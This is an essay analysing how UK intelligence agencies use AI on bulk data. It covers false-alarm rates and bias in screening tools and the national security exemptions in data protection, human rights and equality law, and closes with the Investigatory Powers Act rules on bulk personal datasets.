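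The second comparison is closer to the agencies' own account, which is that they want AI because they have more data than people can read. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that Sir Brian Leveson, as Investigatory Powers Commissioner, warned in 2025 that AI could let investigations cover far more people than before, putting privacy and proportionality at risk and increasing collateral intrusion.

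This also weakens a common defence of collateral intrusion. Some people whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed thought that targeted intrusion needs more scrutiny, since agencies often do little or nothing with data about people of no interest before discarding it. That was reasonable when unread records just sat on a server. But if a model analyses every record to find the ones that matter, it also analyses data about people of no interest.

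The CETaS researchers did not settle the comparison between humans and machines, but they asked officers to consider how intrusion grows as a tool covers more people, and whether the growth is additive or multiplicative. Their interviewees had rarely or never mentioned such scaling effects. With only 14 participants, this is not strong evidence of how the agencies think, but it is a little worrying that practitioners said so little about the effect Privacy International fears most. The researchers also noted that agencies judge proportionality case by case, so each assessment may miss the combined effect of many systems that feed into one another. They suggested that organisations at least count their automated systems and map the connections between them.

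### What the public thinks

Powell, Oswald and Janjeva put some of these questions to the public in a later CETaS study, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025), using a survey and a citizens' panel of 33 people. The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024, and a further 519 people aged 18 to 24, whom it weighted separately (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). Although the survey is often described as a poll of 3,554 adults, the national percentages are based on the 3,035. That is still a good size for a poll, with a nominal margin of error of about two points.

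Support depended heavily on the purpose. Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security* gives these figures for national security agencies collecting and processing personal data:

| Purpose | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign spies | 75% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategy and policies | 52% |
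| Creating automated tools to predict future behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing with commercial organisations | 28% |

Predictive tools were much less popular than investigations, though more people supported them (42%) than opposed them (28%). Computer Weekly reported that just one in ten supported such tools. That is hard to reconcile with the 42% unless it counts only strong support, and the 42% fits better with the reported opposition.

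The results offer little support for Posner's argument. Powell and colleagues found that the public does not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and cares as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. Oswald, who worked on both CETaS studies, has said that collecting data without consent will always be intrusive, even if nobody looks at it. Surveys are relevant to what people can reasonably expect the state to do with their data, but they can't establish whether Oswald is right.

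These results are weaker evidence of support for bulk analysis. The survey's questions about particular kinds of data, such as social media posts, medical records and private messages, concerned processing them for a "person of interest" to the security services or police. Someone could accept MI5 reading a suspected terrorist's messages but object to it using AI to analyse everyone's. Also, 61% of respondents said they understood the agencies' work slightly or not at all, while 7% said they understood it a lot.

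A majority of respondents supported the processing of public social media posts, but support was lower among younger and vulnerable people. Among those aged 18 to 34, 49% supported it, compared with 61% of those over 55. Support was 52% among vulnerable adults and 62% among other adults.

### Errors, bias and false alarms

Privacy International says that some AI systems have reinforced racial and gender biases, and that others have lied, made things up or ignored instructions. This is true of AI in general, but a chatbot's mistakes on ordinary questions are weak evidence of how often a system that GCHQ has tested and configured will misread an intercepted message. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often current models make mistakes in the kind of analysis the agencies do, so the argument has to rely on how such mistakes arise and what an agency might do because of them.

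AI mistakes take different forms in different tasks. A mistranslation may lead an analyst to ignore a threat or investigate a joke. An analyst can check a suspicious sentence in a summary against the original, but has no particular reason to look for something the model left out. When a system ranks or flags people, its mistakes can directly affect someone who has done nothing wrong.

Another problem with flagging is that when real targets are rare, even an extremely accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency screens 60 million people, including 3,000 real targets. This example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that any British agency does this. If the system detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 2,970 targets and almost 60,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in twenty will be right.

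If a system screens *t* targets and *n* other people, with a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *td* / (*td* + *nf*). When *n* is enormous and *t* is small, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if *f* is tiny. For just half the flags to be correct in this example, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.005%, or one innocent person in 20,000, without missing more targets.

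It could instead start with fewer people. Suppose investigators use other intelligence, such as contact with a known network, to select 60,000 people, and that half of the targets are among them. The same system now does far better:

| | Whole population | Narrower pool |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 60,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Targets in the pool | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Targets flagged | 2,970 | 1,485 |
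| Other people flagged | about 60,000 | about 59 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.7% | 96% |
| Targets missed, including those outside the pool | 30 | 1,515 |

The last row shows why an agency might still want to screen everyone. The narrower search wrongly flags about sixty people instead of sixty thousand, but it misses half of the targets, who may include previously unknown people. Earlier CETaS research, which Janjeva and colleagues quote, found that intelligence analysts generally consider a missed threat the most serious kind of error, and are likely to tolerate more false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high. An agency that sets its system to miss fewer threats will flag more innocent people.

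If an officer checks each flag carefully, most of the sixty thousand people flagged may come to no further harm. But the checks themselves intrude on privacy, because the flag gives an officer a reason to look through a person's data and singles that person out for attention. At one hour each, the checks would also occupy nearly forty officers for a year.

Bias affects who is wrongly flagged. Privacy International told Parliament's committee that data used in counterterrorism can reflect historic racial and ethnic bias, for example where police have paid disproportionate attention to certain groups. A model trained on this data may learn to treat membership of a group, or something closely associated with it, as a sign of danger. If officers then investigate more people from that group, they create more records about it, and the next model learns the same association from more data.

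Small differences in error rates between groups matter at this scale. To adapt the example, suppose that 3 million of the 60 million people belong to a minority for whom the false-alarm rate is 0.5% rather than 0.1%. The system would wrongly flag 15,000 of them and about 57,000 other people. The minority would make up 5% of the population but 21% of the people wrongly flagged. The difference would barely change the system's overall accuracy, so an agency would have to measure each group's error rate to find it.

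Banks and insurers also make biased mistakes, but Bellaby argues that the problem is worse in intelligence because agencies act in secret and with the coercive power of the state. Someone refused a loan at least knows about the refusal, whereas someone MI5 wrongly suspects may notice only that airport staff keep stopping them, and can't correct an error they don't know about. Secrecy also deprives the agency of complaints, one of the usual ways an organisation learns that its system is going wrong.

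Privacy International made a similar point at an event alongside a session of the UN Human Rights Council, warning that risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds. The calculation above shows how this could happen even with a careful agency and an excellent model. This is an argument against screening whole populations for rare targets, but it gives much less reason to worry about using AI to translate the messages of people an agency already has good grounds to investigate.

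### From known threats to predictions

More broadly, Privacy International claims that agencies are moving from investigating known threats to making predictions. Forecasting what one person will do is more dangerous to innocent people than searching for patterns, as the Dutch services do. If an agency searches travel records for a route that earlier recruits took and finds an innocent person, an officer can check for evidence of a plot and find none. But if a model predicts that someone will turn violent in three years, the absence of a plot today doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

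The search for unknown plotters, which Privacy International compares to trawling, is much older than current AI. The government gave it as one of its main reasons for bulk powers in 2016.

AI lets an agency ask vaguer questions of the data it holds. Before AI could interpret ordinary language, an analyst had to search for something definite, such as a name, telephone number, keyword or route, and then read the results. With a language model, an analyst can ask a vague question about the sentiment of every message in a collection, without having a name or suspecting anyone beforehand. Agencies used to have too few people to read that many messages, whatever the law allowed, and AI removes much of that limit. This increase in scale, rather than any ability to predict the future, is the best reason to think that AI makes a real difference to bulk powers.

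There is much less evidence that the agencies have changed how they work. Privacy International says only that AI "may fundamentally shift" how they function, and the Dutch review committee's finding of targeted searches suggests otherwise. Babuta and colleagues doubted forecasts of individual behaviour and saw more promise in software that flags important items for a person to review.

Forecasting what individuals will do would also make the false-alarm problem worse. The example's 99% detection rate is far too optimistic for acts that people have not yet decided to commit. An agency would struggle to tell how accurate its system was. If MI5 acted against someone because of a forecast and no attack followed, its records would look much the same whether the forecast had been right or the person had never been dangerous.

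## National security exemptions in data protection, human rights and equality law

Privacy International writes that the agencies "can be exempted" from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. This wording fits data protection law best, because an agency can claim an exemption when national security requires it. It doesn't fit human rights law, which always binds the agencies. It understates the exemption in equality law, because Parliament left the agencies out of the main duties altogether.

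### A separate data protection regime

Most organisations in the UK handle personal data under the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. The *Data Protection Act 2018* has separate rules for police forces in Part 3 and for the intelligence agencies in Part 4. Part 4 covers almost anything an agency does with personal data, including using it to train a model or analysing it with one.

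Part 4 has six principles. An agency must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and for specified, legitimate purposes. The data must be relevant, not excessive, and accurate, and the agency must keep it securely and for no longer than necessary. People also have rights, including the right to see the data an agency holds about them, object to its use and have mistakes corrected.

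Where safeguarding national security requires it, section 110, in *Part 4 Intelligence services processing* (2018), lets an agency claim exemption from nearly all the data protection principles, every individual right, the duty to report data breaches and many of the regulator's enforcement powers. The exemption also covers several criminal offences, including re-identifying people in anonymised data without the consent of the organisation that anonymised it. This is close to the cross-referencing that Bellaby warned about.

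The requirement that processing be lawful always applies. The agency must meet at least one condition in Schedule 9 of the Act, and a further condition in Schedule 10 for sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or political opinions. These conditions are fairly easy to meet because they include carrying out public functions, which is most of what the agencies do.

The agencies must also still comply with section 103, which requires them to consider how a new type of processing would affect people's rights and freedoms before it starts, and to minimise the risks. *Obligations*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, confirms this. Section 110 does not list section 103 among the provisions it can disapply, so even an agency that claims every available exemption must consider how its AI tool will affect people.

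### Who decides that the exemption applies

The agency itself first decides whether the exemption is required. According to the ICO's *Exemptions*, "required" means reasonably necessary, and the agency should show a real possibility that complying with a particular rule would harm national security. The risk can be hypothetical if it is realistic. The ICO stresses that this is not a blanket exemption, and that an agency must follow any rule it can follow without affecting its work.

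A minister can greatly strengthen the agency's position by signing a certificate under section 111. Under *Chapter 6 Exemptions* (2018), the certificate is "conclusive evidence" that national security requires the exemption. It can describe the data in general terms and cover data the agency has not yet collected. Only a Cabinet minister, the Attorney General or the Advocate General for Scotland can sign one.

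James Cleverly signed MI5's certificate when he was Home Secretary, which the regulator publishes as *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State*. It exempts MI5 from the duties to be fair and transparent and to keep data accurate, from much of the right of access, and from the right to object. It also exempts MI5 from the main rights against automated decisions and from the regulator's powers to demand information, enter premises and issue enforcement notices. Lord Cameron signed an almost identical certificate for MI6 when he was Foreign Secretary.

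These certificates cover personnel files and CCTV as well as operational data. They also cover companies that process data on an agency's behalf, if the agency remains legally responsible for the data. A software firm that runs an AI model on MI5's records could therefore benefit from MI5's exemption.

The certificates leave out the rules that data must not be excessive or kept longer than necessary, and the right to have data corrected or erased, although section 110 would have allowed the ministers to include them. MI5 could still claim exemption from these provisions, but without a certificate to settle the matter, it would have to show that the exemption was needed. The omission is relevant to Privacy International's fear that AI encourages agencies to collect more data, because the rule against excessive data limits collection most directly.

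The regulator's guidance is in some tension with the statute. The ICO says that an agency with a certificate still cannot rely on the exemption where complying would do no harm. But the certificate is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, and it also disapplies the enforcement powers the ICO would use against an agency that ignored this advice. The guidance reasonably describes how an agency ought to behave, but the ICO would probably struggle to enforce it.

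### Challenging a certificate

A person directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash it if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat MP, won such an appeal in 2001 under an earlier law with very similar wording. He had asked MI5 whether it held data about him, and MI5 had refused to confirm or deny that it did, relying on a certificate that let it give every such request the same answer.

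The Information Tribunal accepted that MI5 needed to give this answer in many cases, but it quashed the certificate because the exemption was wider than national security required and freed MI5 from having to consider requests individually. The tribunal had no evidence that considering them individually would be unduly burdensome. It also distinguished the minister's decision to issue a certificate from MI5's decision to rely on it, and suggested that a court might be able to review MI5's decision.

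The Home Secretary, David Blunkett, signed a new certificate that December and told Parliament that it took account of the ruling (Hansard, 2001). MI5 released some data to a complainant the following April, according to a later tribunal ruling, but still refused to confirm or deny that it held more. Baker's victory had a lasting effect on the right of access, as today's certificates for MI5 and MI6 require each agency to examine every access request individually. But the certificates impose no similar check before MI5 sets aside the requirements of fairness or accuracy.

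Robert Fryers and Seamus Hogg, who were interned without trial in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, asked for their files in 2013 and received heavily redacted copies. Some of the redacted documents recorded hearings that the men had almost certainly attended. In *Robert Fryers & Anor v The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2024), three Upper Tribunal judges dismissed their appeals against the national security certificates. The judges said they could decide only whether the minister's assessment was lawful, not its merits, and had to allow her wide discretion.

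In a closed hearing without the two men or their lawyers, the judges read every disputed document line by line and questioned police witnesses about the redactions. They declined to appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could have represented the men's interests there.

While Parliament was considering the 2018 Act, Privacy International (2017) objected that these certificates had no expiry date, were opaque and could not be challenged. This is now only partly true. The current certificates have an expiry date, the regulator publishes them unless a minister objects, and Baker had already shown that a challenge can succeed. But Baker and the two internees knew they had been refused information, whereas someone wrongly flagged by an AI tool will rarely know there is anything to appeal against.

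### What changed in 2025

Privacy International's report criticises governments that act on AI for continuing to exempt intelligence agencies from many rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* is a poor example. It changed section 110 of the Data Protection Act 2018 only by inserting "of this Part" three times to clarify cross-references. The agencies' exemption was already so wide that little could be added to it.

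The Act changed much more for the police. Previously, forces could withhold information on national security grounds under a few specific provisions. Since 5 September 2025, a new section 78A has let them disapply most of the data protection principles and all the individual rights in Part 3 where national security requires it. Here too, certificates are available and processing must still be lawful.

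The Act also lets police forces and agencies process data together under the agencies' rules. A force and an agency apply jointly to the Secretary of State for a "designation notice", explaining what they want to do with the data and why national security requires it (*Part 5 Data protection and privacy*). The Secretary of State must consult the Information Commissioner before giving the notice and must review it every year. It lasts up to five years, and the Secretary of State can renew it. The Commissioner publishes a record of each notice, but the Secretary of State can keep the notice's text secret. These provisions came into force on 17 November 2025, according to a timetable by the law firm Magrath (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*).

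A minister told Parliament that this restores the position under the Data Protection Act 1998, when the police and the agencies could share legal responsibility for data (Hansard, 2025). The government also said that a notice covers only the processing described in the application and does not allow open sharing of all data between the organisations (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Both points are fair, but the arrangement still matters for AI. Part 3 normally requires the police to complete a formal data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. If MI5 and a counterterrorism police unit ran a shared model over their combined records under a designation notice, Part 4 would apply instead, and its duty to consider the impact is less detailed. In June 2025 Privacy International joined other groups in a letter, published by Statewatch as *UK undermining data protection rights and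 putting EU agreements at risk*, that criticised the Act's broad exemptions for government and law enforcement. The criticism applies more strongly to the new police powers than to the agencies' exemption, which is largely unchanged.

### Human rights law has no such exemption

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, to act incompatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act contains no national security exemption for these agencies, and ministers cannot exempt them by signing a certificate.

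The Human Rights Act applies to the intelligence agencies, and Privacy International has used it against them. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign And Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the case that led to the disclosure of the files on bulk data, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal quoted the section of the Act that lets people sue public authorities for breaching Convention rights. It found that the agencies' collection of bulk communications data and bulk personal datasets had breached the right to privacy for years, until the government publicly acknowledged these practices in 2015.

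The meaning of "exempted" is therefore not obvious. Article 8 allows proportionate interference with privacy to protect national security, but also to prevent crime or protect health. If this counted as an exemption, every police force and many local councils would be exempt too.

A state can suspend some of its Convention obligations, by making a derogation, during a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A derogation is much closer to an exemption, although a court can still review it. The UK made its most recent one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, so it concerned liberty rather than privacy. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the derogation and ruled that the detention power was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality. The government withdrew the derogation the next year.

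The Human Rights Act also protects a public authority that is carrying out an Act of Parliament which judges cannot interpret compatibly with the Convention. The courts can declare such an Act incompatible but cannot strike it down, so an intelligence agency may lawfully continue acting under it until Parliament changes the law. This could matter if a court found part of the Investigatory Powers Act incompatible with Article 8. But the protection follows from parliamentary sovereignty and applies equally to other public authorities, such as hospitals and schools.

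Privacy International's claim is probably best interpreted to mean that national security weakens human rights protection in practice. Judges give ministers wide discretion on security, and people rarely find out that an agency has analysed their data. Both are serious problems, but neither exempts the agencies from the law. In its briefing on the data protection bill, Privacy International (2018) itself described the right to privacy as part of UK law, protected through the Human Rights Act.

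In *Big Brother Watch v UK* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the court's most senior panel, gave states wide discretion to decide whether they needed bulk interception but less over how they ran it. It required safeguards at every stage, from the decision to collect to the use of the results, and found three main faults in the old British system. Ministers authorised warrants without approval from anyone independent of government. Warrant applications did not set out the categories of search terms, or "selectors", that analysts would use. Analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to a particular person, such as an email address.

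The double lock addresses the first of these criticisms, since a Judicial Commissioner must now approve the minister's decision. The other two are harder to apply to AI, because an analyst can give a language model a vague question instead of a name or phone number. That question might count as a selector, but the court was not considering searches of that kind. If it did not count, one of the court's safeguards would be much less effective for a more intrusive type of search. The court's reasoning suggests that GCHQ would need equivalent controls on what its analysts can ask a model to find, although no court has ruled that it does.

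Babuta and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in their 2020 study for GCHQ. They said that using AI could raise additional human rights questions, which the agencies would have to assess within the existing legal framework, and called for better guidance on how to do so. They assumed that the law applies, but their advice is too general for an officer to use in deciding whether a particular tool is acceptable.

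### Equality law leaves the agencies out

The Equality Act 2010 protects people in Great Britain from discrimination based on characteristics such as sex, religion and race, which includes ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule or practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An AI tool that makes more mistakes about one ethnic group could easily discriminate indirectly, even if nobody gave it information about ethnicity.

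Section 192, the Act's general national security exemption, protects a person who does something to safeguard national security, provided that it is "proportionate to do for that purpose". If someone brings a claim, the court or tribunal decides whether the action was proportionate, and no minister issues a certificate. Privacy International's phrase "can be exempted" would be about right if this modest exemption were the only one.

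The Act's schedules go much further. Section 29, the part of the Act most relevant to surveillance, prohibits discrimination by people who provide services or carry out public functions. But Schedule 3 exempts MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from section 29 entirely. The agencies don't have to show that discrimination was necessary, proportionate or even related to national security.

The three intelligence agencies are also exempt from the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A body must look into the likely effects of a policy before adopting it, but the duty doesn't dictate the result. Schedule 19 lists the authorities that have the duty, including every government department except the three agencies. Section 149 also extends the duty to unlisted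 bodies that carry out public functions, but Schedule 18 excludes the agencies from this extension.

Parliament made these exclusions from equality law permanent in 2010, so nobody decides whether they are needed in a particular case, and there is no certificate to quash. Privacy International therefore has a stronger case on equality law than its wording suggests.

The Equality Act still applies to the agencies as employers. An MI5 officer who loses a promotion because of race can bring a claim, subject to section 192, but the people whose data that officer analyses have no equivalent claim under the Act.

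Schedule 19 lists ministers of the Crown without any exception for national security, so the Home Secretary presumably has the equality duty when deciding whether to approve an MI5 warrant. The duty may have limited effect, because a warrant application can describe the data an agency wants without explaining how well its model works for different groups.

A police force working with MI5 under a designation notice also remains bound by the Equality Act, because the notice changes the data protection rules for the joint project but doesn't affect equality law. MI5 and the police could therefore use the same tool on the same data, but only the police would have to consider whether it was biased.

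### Why the equality duty mattered in Bridges

Because the agencies are excluded from the public sector equality duty, they cannot be challenged under it as Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police. Besides his privacy claim, Bridges argued that the force had breached the duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The Court of Appeal agreed in August 2020.

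The force breached its duty by never trying to find out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. The court said that the force could not delegate this duty to its supplier. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court made no finding that it was.

The supplier had refused to disclose details of the faces it had used to train the software, because it considered them commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable, but said it did not allow the police to meet their own duty. A public body that could not get the information it needed from a supplier would have to test the software itself or find another way to satisfy itself about bias.

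If GCHQ bought the same software and made no checks, nobody could bring this part of the case against it. A claimant would have to show a breach of a Convention right under human rights law, which is much harder than showing that an organisation failed to investigate.

### One biased tool under all three laws

Suppose MI5 has a tool that scores people in its records to help officers decide whom to look at first. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% for one ethnic group and 0.1% for everyone else, the same gap as in the earlier mass-screening example. An officer reviews each flag before taking further action. MI5 has never compared the error rates and doesn't know about the gap.

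Part 4 requires personal data to be accurate, but a high score for an innocent person is not clearly inaccurate. The Act defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact, and a score is more like an opinion about where to look. The duty of fairness fits the problem better, since a tool that repeatedly singles out one ethnic group without good reason treats its members unfairly. However, MI5's certificate disapplies both duties.

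MI5 would still have had to consider the tool's impact on people's rights before using it. It could hardly do this properly without checking how often the tool makes mistakes and about whom. MI5 could not argue that data protection law prevented such a test, because the conditions for using sensitive data include one for equality, as ICO training material on Part 4 notes. But the statute behind this duty does not mention bias or require any particular test, so an agency could write a brief assessment that never compared ethnic groups and argue that it had complied.

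Under the Human Rights Act, the tool's analysis of people's data interferes with their privacy, so MI5 would have to justify it under Article 8. It would also have to comply with Article 14, which prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights and contains no exception for national security. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted since 2007 that statistics can be enough to raise a case of indirect discrimination, and the state must then justify the disparity. MI5 could point to the importance of preventing attacks and to the officer's review of each flag. But MI5 would find it hard to justify a fivefold gap it had never measured, especially if a different threshold or better training data would have reduced it.

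If the tool breached Article 14, the processing would probably also be unlawful under data protection law, because the certificate does not affect the duty to process data lawfully, and that duty normally includes complying with other laws.

The Equality Act would provide no additional protection against MI5's use of the tool. If a police force used the same tool, the Act would require the force to investigate possible bias and would prohibit indirect discrimination that the force could not justify.

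| Rule | Police force | MI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Process data fairly | Applies, unless national security requires an exemption | Disapplied by certificate |
| Consider the impact beforehand | Formal assessment if the risk is high | More general duty to consider the impact |
| Article 8, privacy | Applies | Applies |
| Article 14, discrimination | Applies | Applies |
| Equality Act ban on discrimination in public functions | Applies, subject to section 192 | Does not apply |
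| Public sector equality duty | Applies | Does not apply |

MI5 is therefore not free to discriminate, but no law clearly requires it to check for discrimination before using the tool. Human rights law would apply mainly after the harm, if someone affected learned enough to bring a claim. The duty to consider impact comes closest to requiring such a check, and the government or the regulator could strengthen it considerably with guidance requiring agencies to compare error rates between groups.

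### Whether secrecy requires the exemptions

The usual argument for these exemptions is that disclosure would help the agencies' targets. The UK government's *Factsheet 4 intelligence services processing* (2018) gives the example of tipping off a terrorist suspect. If MI5 had to tell people what data it held about them, a suspect could find out about an investigation by asking.

Refusing only suspects' requests would not solve this problem. If MI5 truthfully told one member of a terrorist cell that it held nothing about him and refused to answer another, the two could guess which of them it was watching. Baker accepted this reasoning in his own appeal, and it is a convincing argument for an exemption from the right of access.

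Secrecy is a much less convincing argument against the duties to be fair and accurate or to consider equality. An officer can measure a model's error rate for each ethnic group inside a secure building, record the result in a classified file and fix the model without telling any target. The certificates mention the need for secrecy, the policy of neither confirming nor denying, and the risk of outsiders entering the agencies' premises. None of these explains why MI5 needs an exemption from the accuracy duty. The certificates also refer more generally to rules that would limit the agencies' ability to do their work, but don't explain how the accuracy duty would do so.

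The government could give better reasons for that exemption than it does. A strict duty of accuracy could cause trouble for intelligence files, which have to include rumours and allegations that may turn out to be false, and for records that MI6 may need to support an officer's false identity. These are reasons to let an agency hold some inaccurate information, but they have little bearing on whether it should test an AI tool.

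The equality duty raises a different difficulty because legal duties lead to litigation. If anyone could challenge MI5 for failing to consider equality, it might have to defend itself by revealing which tools it used. Even unsuccessful claims would take up staff time. This concern is reasonable, but courts and tribunals have ways to deal with it, such as the closed hearing held for Fryers and Hogg. The drawback is that the two men lost partly because of evidence they never saw.

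Northern Ireland, where most of the Equality Act does not apply, has already faced this problem in discrimination law. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of contractors there who said they had lost work because of their religion. A minister's certificate had blocked their claims by stating conclusively that the decisions were made to protect national security. The court found that this had denied them a fair opportunity to bring their case to court. Parliament responded by letting claimants appeal against the certificate to a special tribunal, under rules that can keep sensitive evidence secret. The provision, in *Part VIII Miscellaneous* (2006), of the Northern Ireland Act 1998, protects secrets without abolishing the duty, but it covers only certain discrimination claims.

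Like the intelligence agencies, police forces run informants, intercept communications and investigate terrorists, and they have been subject to the public sector equality duty since 2011. Parliament could extend the duty to the agencies by amending Schedules 18 and 19 to the Equality Act 2010, and send any challenges to a tribunal that can sit in secret.

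## Bulk personal datasets and the models trained on them

Privacy International's case depends most on its fourth premise, that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps when the agencies use AI. The rules on bulk personal datasets are a good test of that premise. They cover much of the data an agency might use to train a model, and Parliament relaxed some of them in 2024 after the agencies complained that the rules hampered training.

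### What counts as a bulk personal dataset

Under section 199 of UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), an agency retains a bulk personal dataset if four conditions are met:

1. The agency obtains a set of information that includes personal data about a number of people.
2. Most of those people are of no interest to the agency and are unlikely to become so.
3. The agency keeps the set for its work after any initial examination.
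4. It holds the set electronically for analysis, or is going to.

Personal data has the same meaning as in data protection law, roughly any information about an identifiable living person, except that it also covers the dead. The Act sets no minimum size for a bulk personal dataset. Read literally, a chess club's membership list could qualify if MI5 loaded it onto a computer for analysis, because most of the members would be of no interest to MI5. A list of five hundred known members of a terrorist group would not qualify, because most of them would be of interest.

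Part 7 of the Act regulates what an agency does with a bulk personal dataset it holds. Anderson (2023) pointed out in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that Part 7 does not limit how the agencies acquire these datasets. It also does not apply to the police. If GCHQ intercepts an email with a customer database attached, the rules on interception govern the database unless a minister and a Judicial Commissioner agree to move it into Part 7.

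### How Part 7 works

Suppose MI6 obtains the passenger records of a foreign airline. It has six months to examine the file and decide whether to keep it, or three months if the file was created in the UK. It can't use the file in investigations during that time. MI6 needs a warrant to keep the file for analysis.

A class warrant covers every dataset of a described type, such as travel records, so the agency can add new ones without asking the minister again. A specific warrant covers one dataset and any later replacements. The agency needs a specific warrant if it thinks the dataset contains health records or "protected data", which broadly means private information. It also needs one if a substantial proportion of the data is sensitive, such as data that reveals people's religion or politics, or if the dataset raises novel or contentious issues.

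Both kinds of warrant go through the double lock, and must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests that are relevant to national security. In an urgent case the minister can issue a specific warrant alone, and a commissioner then has three working days to approve or refuse it.

A warrant lasts twelve months, up from six before October 2024, and the minister can renew it with a commissioner's approval. Anderson recommended the longer period after learning that no minister or commissioner had ever refused a renewal, which suggested to him that few unjustified datasets would be kept longer as a result. That is a fair inference, although the lack of refusals could also mean that the reviews were not very demanding.

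A warrant that allows the agency to examine the dataset as well as keep it must list the operational purposes for which analysts may select data. Each purpose has to be more detailed than "national security", but a warrant can include every purpose on the agencies' approved list, so the purposes do not always limit selection much. Each selection must also be necessary and proportionate. An officer who deliberately breaches these limits when selecting data, knowing or believing that they are doing so, commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years.

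### The agencies' case for lighter rules

The government asked Anderson to prioritise bulk personal datasets in his review. The agencies told him that Part 7 treated all such datasets as highly sensitive, even those that anyone could download. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 typically took more than three months to get a new warrant.

The agencies complained in particular that waiting for permission to use datasets slowed their work on AI. Developers improve a model by trial and error, often swapping one set of training data for another. If each swap takes months, the agencies must either fall behind or make do with less data. Collections of web text were especially difficult because the agencies had to check them for protected data, and nobody can read billions of web pages. Their commercial partners could use the same collections freely. Data scientists, who are hard to recruit, were baffled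 at having to wait months for permission to use standard training data. GCHQ spoke from experience, having already used bulk personal datasets to build a model that searches documents in English and a foreign language at once.

Anderson's team spent long periods inside the three agencies and accepted much of this. The agencies had the least trouble with the double lock, which they called reasonably efficient. They lost far more time to the checks before a warrant, the special storage, and the written justifications for examining data, which Anderson thought could become a cut-and-paste exercise.

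Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of the safeguards, which they already considered "wholly inadequate". Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had prevented Part 7 from achieving its aims, and that the agencies needed stricter rules. Liberty also objected to bulk powers in principle. The enormous web collections used to train modern language models are a reasonable answer to Privacy International's point about technology. But although the safeguards delayed the agencies' work, that doesn't show they protected nothing.

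Anderson thought the deregulation would be relatively minor. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of the datasets they held would qualify for lighter rules, and GCHQ estimated closer to 8%. These are percentages of datasets, and one large collection of web pages could contain personal data about more people than many smaller datasets combined.

The agencies had originally wanted to decide for themselves which datasets qualified. Anderson's main condition for supporting the change was that a Judicial Commissioner approve the decision, either for the individual dataset or for its class, because an agency would always have an interest in placing a dataset under the lighter rules. He also recommended that a minister authorise each class.

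### What Parliament added in 2024

Part 7A sets lighter rules for datasets with low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. To decide whether a dataset qualifies, an agency must consider all the circumstances, particularly the five factors listed in section 226A: the nature of the data, how far people made it public or agreed to its publication, whether it was subject to editorial control or professional standards, how widely known it is, and how far others have already used it in public.

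The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, grants an individual authorisation for each dataset. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve it first. The agency can also grant a category authorisation, which describes a type of dataset. Once a commissioner has approved the category, the agency can authorise datasets within it without further approval.

The commissioner reviews much less under Part 7A than under Part 7, checking only whether the dataset or category meets the privacy test. The agency alone decides whether keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. It can keep the data for any of its functions, and Part 7A contains no list of operational purposes and no offence of wrongful selection.

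Parliament therefore met Anderson's condition about judicial approval but gave ministers no role in authorising categories, a role he had valued for political accountability. He had also envisaged that agencies would notify a commissioner of each dataset they added to an approved class. Part 7A instead requires each agency to report to the Secretary of State once a year on the datasets it has authorised.

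Part 7B made the law stricter by requiring a double-lock warrant when an agency analyses a bulk personal dataset on somebody else's computers without obtaining a copy. Part 7 had never covered this, and IPCO had asked the government in 2019 to consider bringing such datasets under its oversight. Part 7B applies only if the holder gives the agency a kind of access that is not generally available, so GCHQ would not need a Part 7B warrant to use a data broker's ordinary commercial service. The detailed procedures are in the Home Office's *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025).

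| | Part 7 | Part 7A | Part 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets covered | Those the agency holds | Those it holds with low or no reasonable expectation of privacy | Those someone else holds |
| Who authorises | Minister | Agency head or an official | Minister |
| Permitted grounds | National security, serious crime, related economic interests | Any function of the agency | Same as Part 7 |
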